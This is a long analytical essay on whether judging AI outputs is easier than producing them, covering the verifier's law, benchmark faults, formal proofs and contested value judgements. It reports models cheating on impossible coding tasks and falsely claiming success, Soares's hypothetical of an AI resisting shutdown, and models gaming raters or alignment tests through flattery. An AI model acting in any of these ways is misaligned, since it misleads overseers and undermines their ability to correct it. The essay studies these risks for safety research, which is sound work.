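Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more pessimistic than Wentworth. He set out his view in 2022 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", of which MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a revised version. He too uses an air conditioner as an example. Someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on laws of physics they don't know. Yudkowsky expects people to be in the same position when a much more capable AI shows them a plan. The AI will have searched through options they would never consider, and the plan's effects will depend on parts of the world they don't understand.

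He argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. But people can't use their own knowledge to check where a plan leads if it relies on things only the AI has worked out. He concludes that no plan is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for humans to make safe by checking it.

The dilemma leaves out plans that people could check but could never have devised. Someone stuck on a Sudoku can still check the completed grid. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that checking a plan means predicting its effects, and that this takes much the same knowledge as making the plan. That is plausible for a plan to influence human minds, which people understand poorly, but less so for a machine that engineers can test one part at a time. Christiano considers Yudkowsky's position clearly overconfident,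 because he finds verification much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. Testing a quantum computer, for example, is much easier than building one. Yudkowsky's medieval reader could have switched on the air conditioner and felt the cold air, although testing doesn't help with a plan that could be catastrophic the first time it is tried.

Yudkowsky's claim about human raters applies to ordinary training as well. He argues that their errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so a model that learns from their feedback will learn the errors too. Averaging more ratings reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose raters' scores vary at random with a standard deviation of two points, and every rater also adds half a point for answers that sound confident. Averaging 100 independent ratings cuts the random error to 0.2 points but does not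 reduce the half-point bias. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would also give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

This conflicts with Lambert's rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little systematic bias. But even a small bias can matter a lot under strong optimisation. With the weak penalty considered earlier (η = 0.1), the extra half point would multiply the odds of a confident answer by about 150. Experiments are needed to measure how far real policies exploit their raters, and the results will depend on how hard developers train against the ratings.

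Yudkowsky goes much further, arguing that an AI that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters, since it could secure high scores by replacing them with something else that produces them. That would take an extraordinarily powerful system, but even an ordinary chatbot can learn to sound confident because its raters like it.

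## The case that easy checking helps capability more than alignment

Even if judging is usually easier than producing, alignment could still fall behind capability. Training improves a model fastest at whatever developers can score easily and accurately. If that is mostly skills such as mathematics and programming, easy checking speeds up capability more than alignment.

### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed a rule of thumb: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify, and lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

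- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Developers can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

Most benchmarks lack the last property, but averaging over many pass-or-fail questions gives a smooth score anyway.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one, has all five properties. A program can quickly check whether a proposed arrangement fits, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by what Wei calls a very clever form of guess-and-check. A good answer to one unsolved problem can be valuable even if the system learns nothing from it about other problems.

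For other tasks, checking a solution takes longer than proposing one. Anyone can suggest a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation sometimes makes checking faster. Once programmers have written a good set of tests, they can check thousands of solutions without reading the code, although the tests may have faults.

Wei treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers shows why. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer, and a program scores each one 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, the algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the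 wrong ones get −0.25. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Because no person has to read the solutions, developers can repeat this an enormous number of times.

A checker's accuracy matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. Out of a hundred attempts, the checker would accept about six answers, five of them wrong, so training would mostly reinforce mistakes. Programs that check formal proofs almost never accept a wrong one, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to training.

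Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is an early example that fits Wei's prediction. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and its training reinforced the proofs that passed. AlphaProof solved a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that only five contestants solved.

### Why reality corrects skills but not aims

Physical results can also serve as a check. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will build bridges that fall down, whether or not anyone is grading the work. Soares bases his prediction that capabilities will generalise further than alignment on this kind of feedback. He argues that many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as many facts about counting apples follow from the same arithmetic. He compares good capabilities to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But systems that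 develop these capabilities can still have different goals. A bridge-builder and a bank robber both benefit from understanding steel, and neither acquires the other's aims by learning more about it.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave humans hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do that at the time. It also gave them intelligence, which later carried over to rocket engineering. The aim of leaving more descendants didn't carry over in the same way, and people invented condoms once they understood reproduction well enough to plan for it.

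He expects something similar from AI. In his hypothetical example, developers train a system to accept being shut down, avoid doing damage and answer moral questions well, and they conclude that alignment was easy. When the system's abilities suddenly become much greater, it infers that being shut down would interfere with almost any of its goals, and the training on shutdown fails.

The analogy with natural selection has weaknesses. Soares accepts that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did because they can inspect their products and plan ahead. Early humans also had no concept of reproductive fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it, whereas a language model learns a lot about human values before anyone trains it to act on them. Soares anticipates this point and argues that a system's good answers to moral questions are little evidence of what it will do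 later. He may be right, but, as he acknowledges, this makes his prediction hard to test on current models.

A 2026 post written at the AI company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, explains the asymmetry with a smaller example. Suppose a model has learned from a quirk in its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. If it later gets a logarithm wrong while simulating a suspension bridge and the simulation fails, it can trace the failure to the logarithm and learn to ignore its hunch. Now suppose that raters meant to reward niceness but also rewarded flattery, and that the model ended up wanting people to depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but the desire causes no such failure, so whether the model tries to change depends on what else it wants.

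One objection is that the model might want to have whatever values its trainers intended. The post answers that trainers would first have to instil that desire and make it strong enough to override the model's other desires. This may be more than trainers need. If the model were merely willing to report its odd desires, its trainers could correct them, although they would then have to judge whether the correction had worked.

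The post also argues that training can improve general ability even when developers make mistakes. If they meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia, the model would be worse at weather than they hoped but might still become smarter. Similarly, a model that scores well on hard mathematics probably reasons well, and even cheating a good checker takes some intelligence. A high score on an alignment test is much weaker evidence of alignment, because a capable model can work out what the graders want without caring about what they want.

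This makes it risky for an alignment plan to assume that good behaviour on cases people can check will carry over to cases they can't. But forecasts of AI capability often make a similar assumption, and neural networks regularly do generalise from examples to new cases. Anyone who rejected the assumption on principle would struggle to explain why language models work at all, so how far good behaviour carries over has to be measured.

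The disagreement also comes partly from different assumptions about supervision. If people score most of what an AI does, their judgements keep shaping its aims while its tasks improve its skills. An AI that learns on its own for months still gets feedback on its skills from the results of its actions, but nobody corrects its aims. Soares's argument is considerably stronger for that kind of system than for a chatbot whose every training answer gets a score.

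### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The same asymmetry may affect research on alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use a distinction they credit to Leike. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Most research mixes the two:

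| | Crisp task | Fuzzy task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability work | Raising a model's score on a coding benchmark | Deciding whether a research idea is promising |
| Alignment work | Writing the code for an honesty test | Deciding what the test's results imply about a more capable model |

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. They expect alignment research to involve more fuzzy tasks than capability research because researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much they can learn from these.

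Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, says the difficulty lies in turning vague concerns into precise questions. For example, researchers might define deception as stating something the model internally represents as false. They could test for that, but they would miss cases where the model misleads people with true statements. Africa thinks AI can suggest such definitions but can't yet replace human judgement about whether they capture the right concern. In March 2026, Africa expected this to remain true for at least 18 months.

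Capability research also involves fuzzy judgements, but developers eventually get better feedback on them than they do in alignment research. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives the example of a document about company culture, which nobody can score directly but whose effects may show up in profits. Benchmarks can show whether a research idea improves capabilities, and a bad idea mostly costs money. The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Griffin compares the choice between safe and realistic tests to drug testing, where an experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what the drug does to a patient.

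Skill at crisp tasks might still carry over to fuzzy ones. Language models write well, for example, even though writing is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so developers could train models on it directly. The models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence that skill will carry over to tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues also consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may only learn to predict misleading results.

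Imperfect checks already cause problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, and impossible tasks are an extreme case because cheating is the only way to pass. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current misbehaviour mainly to poor incentives in training on tasks that are hard to grade, rather than to coherent hidden goals. That would fit the verifier's law, because models would be behaving worst on the tasks where checking is weakest.

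### Can developers score good behaviour?

Cheating is a problem for capability as well. A programmer has little use for a model that fakes its test results, so AI developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their checks. This should help with the failures customers notice, but much less with those they don't.

Defenders of the original argument can also point out that a better language model can supply a better reward model as well as a better policy, so judging can improve along with capability. But a reward model that predicts human preferences more accurately may also reproduce the raters' shared mistakes more accurately, as Yudkowsky warned.

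The most direct reply is that developers can score much of the behaviour they want, such as following instructions or admitting a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tests how far rewarding such behaviour carries over. The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, and used a language model to generate difficult conversations in which each trait mattered. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier really exists. The scoring criteria reward the assistant for clearly retracting the claim and not inventing another citation.

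These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and ordinary training data made up the rest. A comparison model trained on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computing power. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed alignment evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code.

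This is good evidence that good behaviour learned through scoring can carry over to new topics, and it counts against the idea that easy scoring only improves skills. It doesn't show that alignment keeps pace with capability, because the experiment compared two models trained with equal computing power rather than measuring alignment as capability grew. The evaluations also can't rule out that the model partly learned what graders look for.

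Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether models that do well on one alignment evaluation tend to do well on others. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on every evaluation. That is higher than chance would produce, but too low to offer developers much guidance. Noisy evaluations and the narrow choice of models could explain some of the weak correlation. Still, developers seem to lack a single alignment score that they can raise as confidently as they raise mathematics scores.

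A core question for Griffin is whether alignment researchers can find tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Developers could train a model on non-experts' scores, ask experts to score the results, and repeat the experiment with more capable models. If the experts' scores rose with the models' abilities, that would support the view that judgement keeps up with capability. If only the non-experts' scores rose, easy checking would be making the work more persuasive but not better.

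That experiment would test how training affects the quality of the work, but not Soares's claim about aims. To test that claim, researchers could let a model with a known flaw in its aims learn from unsupervised tasks for a long time, then see whether the flaw shrinks as its factual errors do. Soares expects the break only when systems become much more capable, so a good result on a weaker model would probably not persuade him. He says he could change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without the break, but he hasn't specified which ones and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

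## Whether a value judgement can be checked like a proof or a program

Developers can raise mathematics scores with confidence because they can use a program to check which proofs are right. Much of the intuition that judging is easy comes from proofs and programs. How far that intuition applies to judging whether outcomes are good or bad depends on what a proof checker or a set of tests establishes.

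### What a proof checker establishes

In Lean, a mathematician writes a formal statement, a person or an AI writes a proof of it, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the proof passes, the statement follows from the rules, but the kernel can't check whether the statement means what the mathematician had in mind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such mismatches in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Its automated checks covered about 10,000 problems, including several versions of the same collections, and raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, they also produced proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

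Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean. The formal version of one combinatorics problem included a condition that nothing could satisfy. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could solve the problem almost at once without doing any combinatorics.

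*Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of more than 7,500 formal statements run by Google DeepMind. Contributors have fixed 291 that didn't capture the intended mathematics. The original question can be faulty too. When contributors tried to formalise one of Paul Erdős's questions, they found it needed several conditions nobody had written down, and the question itself had to change.

Mathematicians know about this risk. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of another Erdős problem. When Anh Nguyễn (2025) asked in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. The statement did contain an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

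Even so, reading a statement is usually far easier than proving it, and experts can do it in advance. The conditions for judging were close to ideal when OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, because OpenAI hadn't written the formal statement itself. The statement was already in *Formal Conjectures*, and OpenAI used it with only technical changes.

### What tests miss in a program

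Most software has no complete formal statement of what it should do. Instead, programmers write tests that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI programming, uses such tests to grade models on 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model gets the problem description and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds if every test passes after its change.

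Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models couldn't solve reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked work beyond the described task. In one case, the tests covered three bugs that a programmer had originally fixed together, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

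At least 16% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, counting the 362 that OpenAI didn't re-examine as sound. The research group Epoch AI had been confident that the figure was between 5% and 10%. Passing the tests could also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a memorised detail from the project's release notes.

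These faults mostly led the benchmark to reject good work, but accepting bad work is worse for oversight. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The adjustment was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which their projects had already merged. Some of the rejected AI-written changes had poor style, while others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The models had a single attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't read the result as a limit on their ability.

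The coding company Cognition built a benchmark that judges code by whether a maintainer would merge it. In one example from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move. The model's code failed the maintainer's criteria for this reason.

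Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both. At the benchmark's launch in October, the best model scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

FrontierCode gives some support to the view that judges can turn unwritten standards into checks, but developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Less laborious efforts have gone less well. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that incomplete fixes passed.

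### Finding a flaw and ruling flaws out

One of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified shows why tests leave so much open. The web framework Django used a short pattern to check usernames, which OpenAI reprinted in its audit. As a Python function, the check looks like this:

```python
import re

def valid_username(name):
    # allow only letters, digits and the characters _ . @ + -
    return re.match(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', name) is not None
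```

The function accepts `"alice"` and rejects an empty name and `"bob smith"`, which contains a space. A busy reviewer might stop there. But the function also accepts `"alice\n"`, where `\n` is an invisible line break, because `$` in Python matches just before a final line break as well as at the end of the string. Changing `$` to `\Z` fixes the bug.

Anyone who doubts the bug can run the function on that one input, so `"alice\n"` is a certificate for the claim "this function accepts a forbidden name". The claim "this function accepts no forbidden name" covers every possible string. There are more than 10²¹ ten-character ASCII strings alone, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 37,000 years to test them all.

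If F(x) means "the program fails on input x", the two claims are

- there is some x with F(x) (the program has a flaw);
- for every x, not F(x) (the program has no flaw).

If x is short and F(x) is quick to check, the question "does the program have a flaw?" is in NP, because a "yes" has a short certificate. The question "is the program free of flaws?" is in co-NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have certificates that are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP differ. If they do, no system of short certificates can cover every program that is free of flaws.

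Some of these claims still have short proofs. The corrected username pattern allows only the listed characters from the first position to the last, which is enough to show that no others get through. Mathematicians often prove claims about infinitely many cases. Epoch AI requires formal proofs in one of its benchmarks because most open problems ask for a general proof, rather than an object that a computer can check. But if NP and co-NP differ, claims of this kind are not guaranteed to have short proofs.

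Testing can also provide statistical evidence that a program works. If a program handles 3,000 random inputs without failing, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs of that kind. That may be enough for a spelling checker. But a flaw that affects one input in a million has a 0.3% chance of appearing in those tests, and an attacker will choose that input on purpose.

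A plan for acting in the world has the same logical form, with courses of events in place of inputs. An engineer can show that a plan for a chemical plant has a serious flaw by describing how the backup valve could freeze in cold weather, causing the pressure to rise and the tank to burst. A manager who couldn't have found this flaw can still follow the explanation. To show that the plan has no serious flaw, the engineer has to rule out every course of events that ends badly, and nobody has a complete list of those. The best evidence that judging is easier than producing is that people can confirm a flaw when someone points it out, but this concerns the easier claim, that a plan has a flaw.

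A search that finds no errors may be weak evidence that a statement is correct. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI. A person then proved them wrong by constructing counterexamples.

### Hashes, signatures and the demand for proof

Hashes, like Leike's examples of handwritten signatures and encrypted pictures, are easier to produce than to check. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Computing the string takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

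The producer of a hash or a signature can make the check easy. The sender of a hash can hand over the original file, and the judge can hash it and compare the results. A digital signature is a number that anyone can check with a public key but that, as far as anyone knows, only the holder of the matching secret key can feasibly compute. The same reply applies to Wentworth's example of programs that halt, because the judge can insist on a proof that the program halts and reject the program if no proof comes.

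This shifts work onto the producer, as defenders of the evaluation advantage want. But someone still has to state what the proof must establish, and for ordinary software that can take as much effort as writing the program. That statement is also easy to get wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written code with formal proofs, includes a task that requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't say whether single-digit months and days are acceptable. A programmer could prove a program correct under either reading, and it might still reject dates that many users consider valid.

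Wentworth's point about clients who don't know what to ask for also applies here. For example, Leike notes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that an attacker can plant hidden behaviour in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know about this attack wouldn't think to ask for a proof about the random numbers.

For most plans, the producer can't supply a formal proof, because nobody has written down exact rules for how people, markets or diseases behave. The producer can offer only an argument, and the judge has to decide whether it is sound. Rejecting every plan without a proof would be safe in one sense, but it would rule out nearly everything people want an AI to do.

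### What fixes the test for a good outcome

Even with the line-break bug fixed, the username function may have another flaw. In Python, `\w` matches letters from many alphabets, so someone can register a second "alice" whose first letter is a Cyrillic character that looks exactly like a Latin "a". Whether this is a flaw depends on what the site's owners want. They may care most about welcoming Russian users or about preventing impersonation, and a programmer can't find out which by testing the code. Once the owners decide, the programmer can check whether the function does what they want.

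The maintainers in METR's experiment had the same kind of authority over their projects. No one has comparable authority over what makes an outcome good for everybody it affects. This matters less in plain cases such as injury, theft and fraud. If an AI that manages someone's savings moves them into a stranger's account without permission, almost everyone who learns the facts will call that unacceptable, without needing a theory of property. Fraud takes longer to uncover because the facts are harder to establish, but once an investigator produces a forged invoice, people quickly judge it wrong. People also recognise many of the exceptions easily, such as a surgeon cutting a patient who has consented.

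Other judgements remain difficult when all the facts are known. Suppose two policies lead to different futures, and suppose, generously, that someone can measure each person's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | People | Wellbeing of each | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future A | 10 billion | 8 | 80 billion | 8 |
| Future B | 30 billion | 4 | 120 billion | 4 |

A program can check the arithmetic, but it can't settle whether total or average wellbeing matters more, or whether both are the wrong measure. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, partly because each simple rule has consequences that most people dislike. Maximising the total can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happier one. Maximising the average implies that adding happy people makes the world worse if they are slightly less happy than everyone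 else.

Trade-offs between living people are similarly hard to judge, for example when a health service has to choose between paying for one expensive life-saving treatment and relieving pain for thousands. Unfamiliar futures may be harder still. If people could run copies of themselves as software, or take a drug that abolished grief, a judge would have an immediate reaction but no experience of such a life to base it on. Jason Wei's first condition for easy training is that everyone agrees what good solutions are, and these questions don't meet it, however little time or money checking takes.

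### What agreement between raters can show

Leike's figure for OpenAI's contractors, who agreed with each other on 70–80% of comparisons, is compatible with very different explanations. Here are three that would each produce agreement of about 75%:

- Every comparison has a right answer, and each contractor independently finds it 85% of the time. Two of them then agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases.
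- Half of the comparisons are clear and everyone agrees on them. The other half are matters of taste, on which contractors split evenly. They agree in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of cases.
- Contractors make no mistakes, but 85% of them want one thing from an answer and 15% want the opposite. Two contractors chosen at random again agree in 74.5% of cases.

If contractors disagree because of careless mistakes, a majority of nine would be correct more than 99% of the time. If half of the comparisons are matters of taste, a majority vote on those is no better than tossing a coin. If a minority consistently wants something else, the majority will outvote it almost every time, and a reward model will learn the majority's values as though they were correct. A single agreement rate can't separate careless mistakes from lasting disagreements, but collecting many ratings of each answer and asking the same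 people again a month later would help.

The contractors also compared answers to ordinary requests from OpenAI's customers. People probably agree less about how large a population should be than about which of two emails is better written. Even strong agreement would be limited evidence that a moral judgement is correct, since many past societies broadly accepted slavery.

### Wei Dai on checking philosophy

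Anyone who wants to do better than counting votes on contested values needs a way to tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, doubts that people have a quick one. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares traditional philosophy to an endless debate in which people keep answering arguments with counterarguments. Dai suggests that philosophy may be a general method of solving problems that has high computational complexity, which would explain why the discussions never seem to finish.

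The logical notation used for programs can also describe when a thesis is secure: for every objection there is a reply, such that for every objection to that reply there is a further reply, and so on. Chess has the same structure, and looking one move further ahead makes the analysis much longer. Debate between two AIs is one proposal for helping a weaker judge check long exchanges like this. Dai's suggestion is only an analogy, though, because nobody has turned "is this philosophical thesis true?" into a formal problem whose complexity could be measured.

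Philosophers sometimes recognise a mistake quickly. Many of them used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. A simpler one is a person who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. Their belief about the time is true and reasonable, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. Gettier persuaded most philosophers that the definition was wrong, yet more than sixty years later they haven't agreed on a replacement. This is roughly what we would expect if finding a flaw is easier than ruling flaws out.

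Dai also worries that AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms. Philosophy lacks the fast, easy feedback of mathematics and programming, so an AI may simply get better at inventing plausible ideas and convincing people of them. This is a forecast, and AI could also help by finding counterexamples that people can check. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at exposing bad arguments as fast as it gets better at making them.

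Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* sets out a more hopeful plan. Philosophers would assess AIs for philosophical competence until some were better than any living person, and those AIs would then assess the next generation. The plan resembles Leike's chain of assistants, and its weak point is the assessment. A mathematics teacher can recognise when a student has become the better mathematician, because the student solves problems the teacher couldn't and the solutions can be checked. Philosophers have few problems with agreed answers to use as tests. If they partly reward agreement with their own opinions, later generations of AI may inherit those opinions along with the skill.

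### Judgement after reflection

One response to unreliable judges is to rely on the judgements they make, or would make, under better conditions. The philosopher John Rawls gave special weight to considered judgements, which people make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. Idealised theories of value go further and hold that what is good for a person, or right by their own standards, is what they would favour if they knew all the relevant facts and had reflected for as long as they liked. These theories explain how today's raters can all be wrong without assuming that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

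The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values* that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. For example, someone who first hears the case for maximising total wellbeing may end up with different convictions from someone who first hears the case for maximising average wellbeing. Choosing which possible future self to trust is itself a value judgement, so appealing to reflection doesn't remove the need for one.

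An AI could predict, perhaps correctly, that its overseers would approve of a plan after a century of reflection, but it couldn't give them short evidence of this. It could give them an argument that persuades them today, but to tell whether the argument had improved their judgement or manipulated it, they would already need to know which kinds of influence count as improvement.

Defenders of the evaluation advantage have a good reply. Different ways of reflecting probably agree about a great deal, and it is hard to imagine a sensible one that ends in approval of robbing pensioners for fun. A judge could therefore accept only plans that do well on almost any reasonable view, and prefer plans that people can reverse later. Supervising an AI in this way doesn't require anyone to solve population ethics first. But some decisions can't wait. Suppose an AI draws up next year's budget for a hospital,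 and people make these claims about it:

| Claim about the budget | What would settle it |
| --- | --- |
| It pays a supplier that doesn't exist | One false invoice |
| It pays no false suppliers | A check of every payment |
| It will save more lives than last year's budget | Several years of results, compared with a good estimate of what would otherwise have happened |
| It divides money fairly between premature babies and people with dementia | No agreed test |

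Judges can quickly recognise that an outcome is unacceptable when someone shows them a plain wrong, such as the false invoice. Ruling out further fraud takes much longer, although auditors know how to go about it. Two judges may disagree about whether the outcome is fair and have nothing like the invoice to show each other, even though the question can feel just as easy because most people have an immediate opinion.

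## How much better language models judge than produce

Researchers can measure the evaluation advantage directly on questions with agreed answers. They have a model answer each question many times, have the same model or another one judge the answers, and compare the judgements with an answer key. Most of these experiments don't train the answering model to score well with the judge, so judging is much easier than it would be in reinforcement learning.

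### Counting right answers and right choices

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, and a judge then picks one answer per question. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Questions out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The first answer is right | 40 |
| The answer the judge picks is right | 50 |
| At least one of the ten answers is right | 70 |

Picking at random would give about 40 right answers, and a perfect judge would get 70. This judge covers a third of that distance.

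Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for either part of the distance. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the improvement from judging, which is 10 points here, so a larger gap means better judging. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the possible improvement that judging misses, which is 20 points here, so a larger gap means worse judging.

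A judge can get most of its verdicts right and still be useless. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a judge's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of what it accepts is right, a gain of 27 points. If it accepted 60% of the wrong ones, the gain would fall to 10 points. The gain therefore depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that a judge accepts.

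### Early results

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and then judge their own work. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method of judging. Larger models did gain, and with one method the relative gain rose steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. The relative gain is the share of the possible improvement that judging achieves:

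(accuracy after judging − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

Going from 40% to 70% and going from 90% to 95% are both relative gains of a half, because each closes half the gap to 100%. The absolute gain did not show the trend seen in the relative gain.

Most of the models failed at sudoku, the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check. On four-by-four puzzles, Song and colleagues found that Qwen-2 models with up to seven billion parameters gained essentially nothing from judging their own grids. The 72-billion-parameter version improved from 9% correct to 26%. Complexity theory guarantees that a short check exists, but not that a given model can carry it out.

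On trivia questions, the gain from judging was less than one percentage point at every model size. This makes sense because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed has little to check its guess against.

A year earlier, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) had reported results that seemed to show that language models are worse at judging answers than at producing them. The paper compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, testing both how well they wrote answers and how well they chose between given answers. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a document when the alternatives were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

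The paradox is about how models compare with people, so it doesn't show that the models were worse at judging than at producing. The two scores aren't really comparable, because a model can write an acceptable summary by sticking to safe statements, while choosing between summaries may require it to spot errors it would never have made. But an overseer needs a judge to spot subtle errors, so the 19% was a good reason to worry about the judges of 2023.

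### Facts, computations and matters of taste

Some of the conflict between these results may come from treating different abilities as the same. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can pick a name from a list but can't remember it unaided. A computational gap is the difference between checking a solution and finding one, which is the subject of the P versus NP question. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and writing it, which few people can do.

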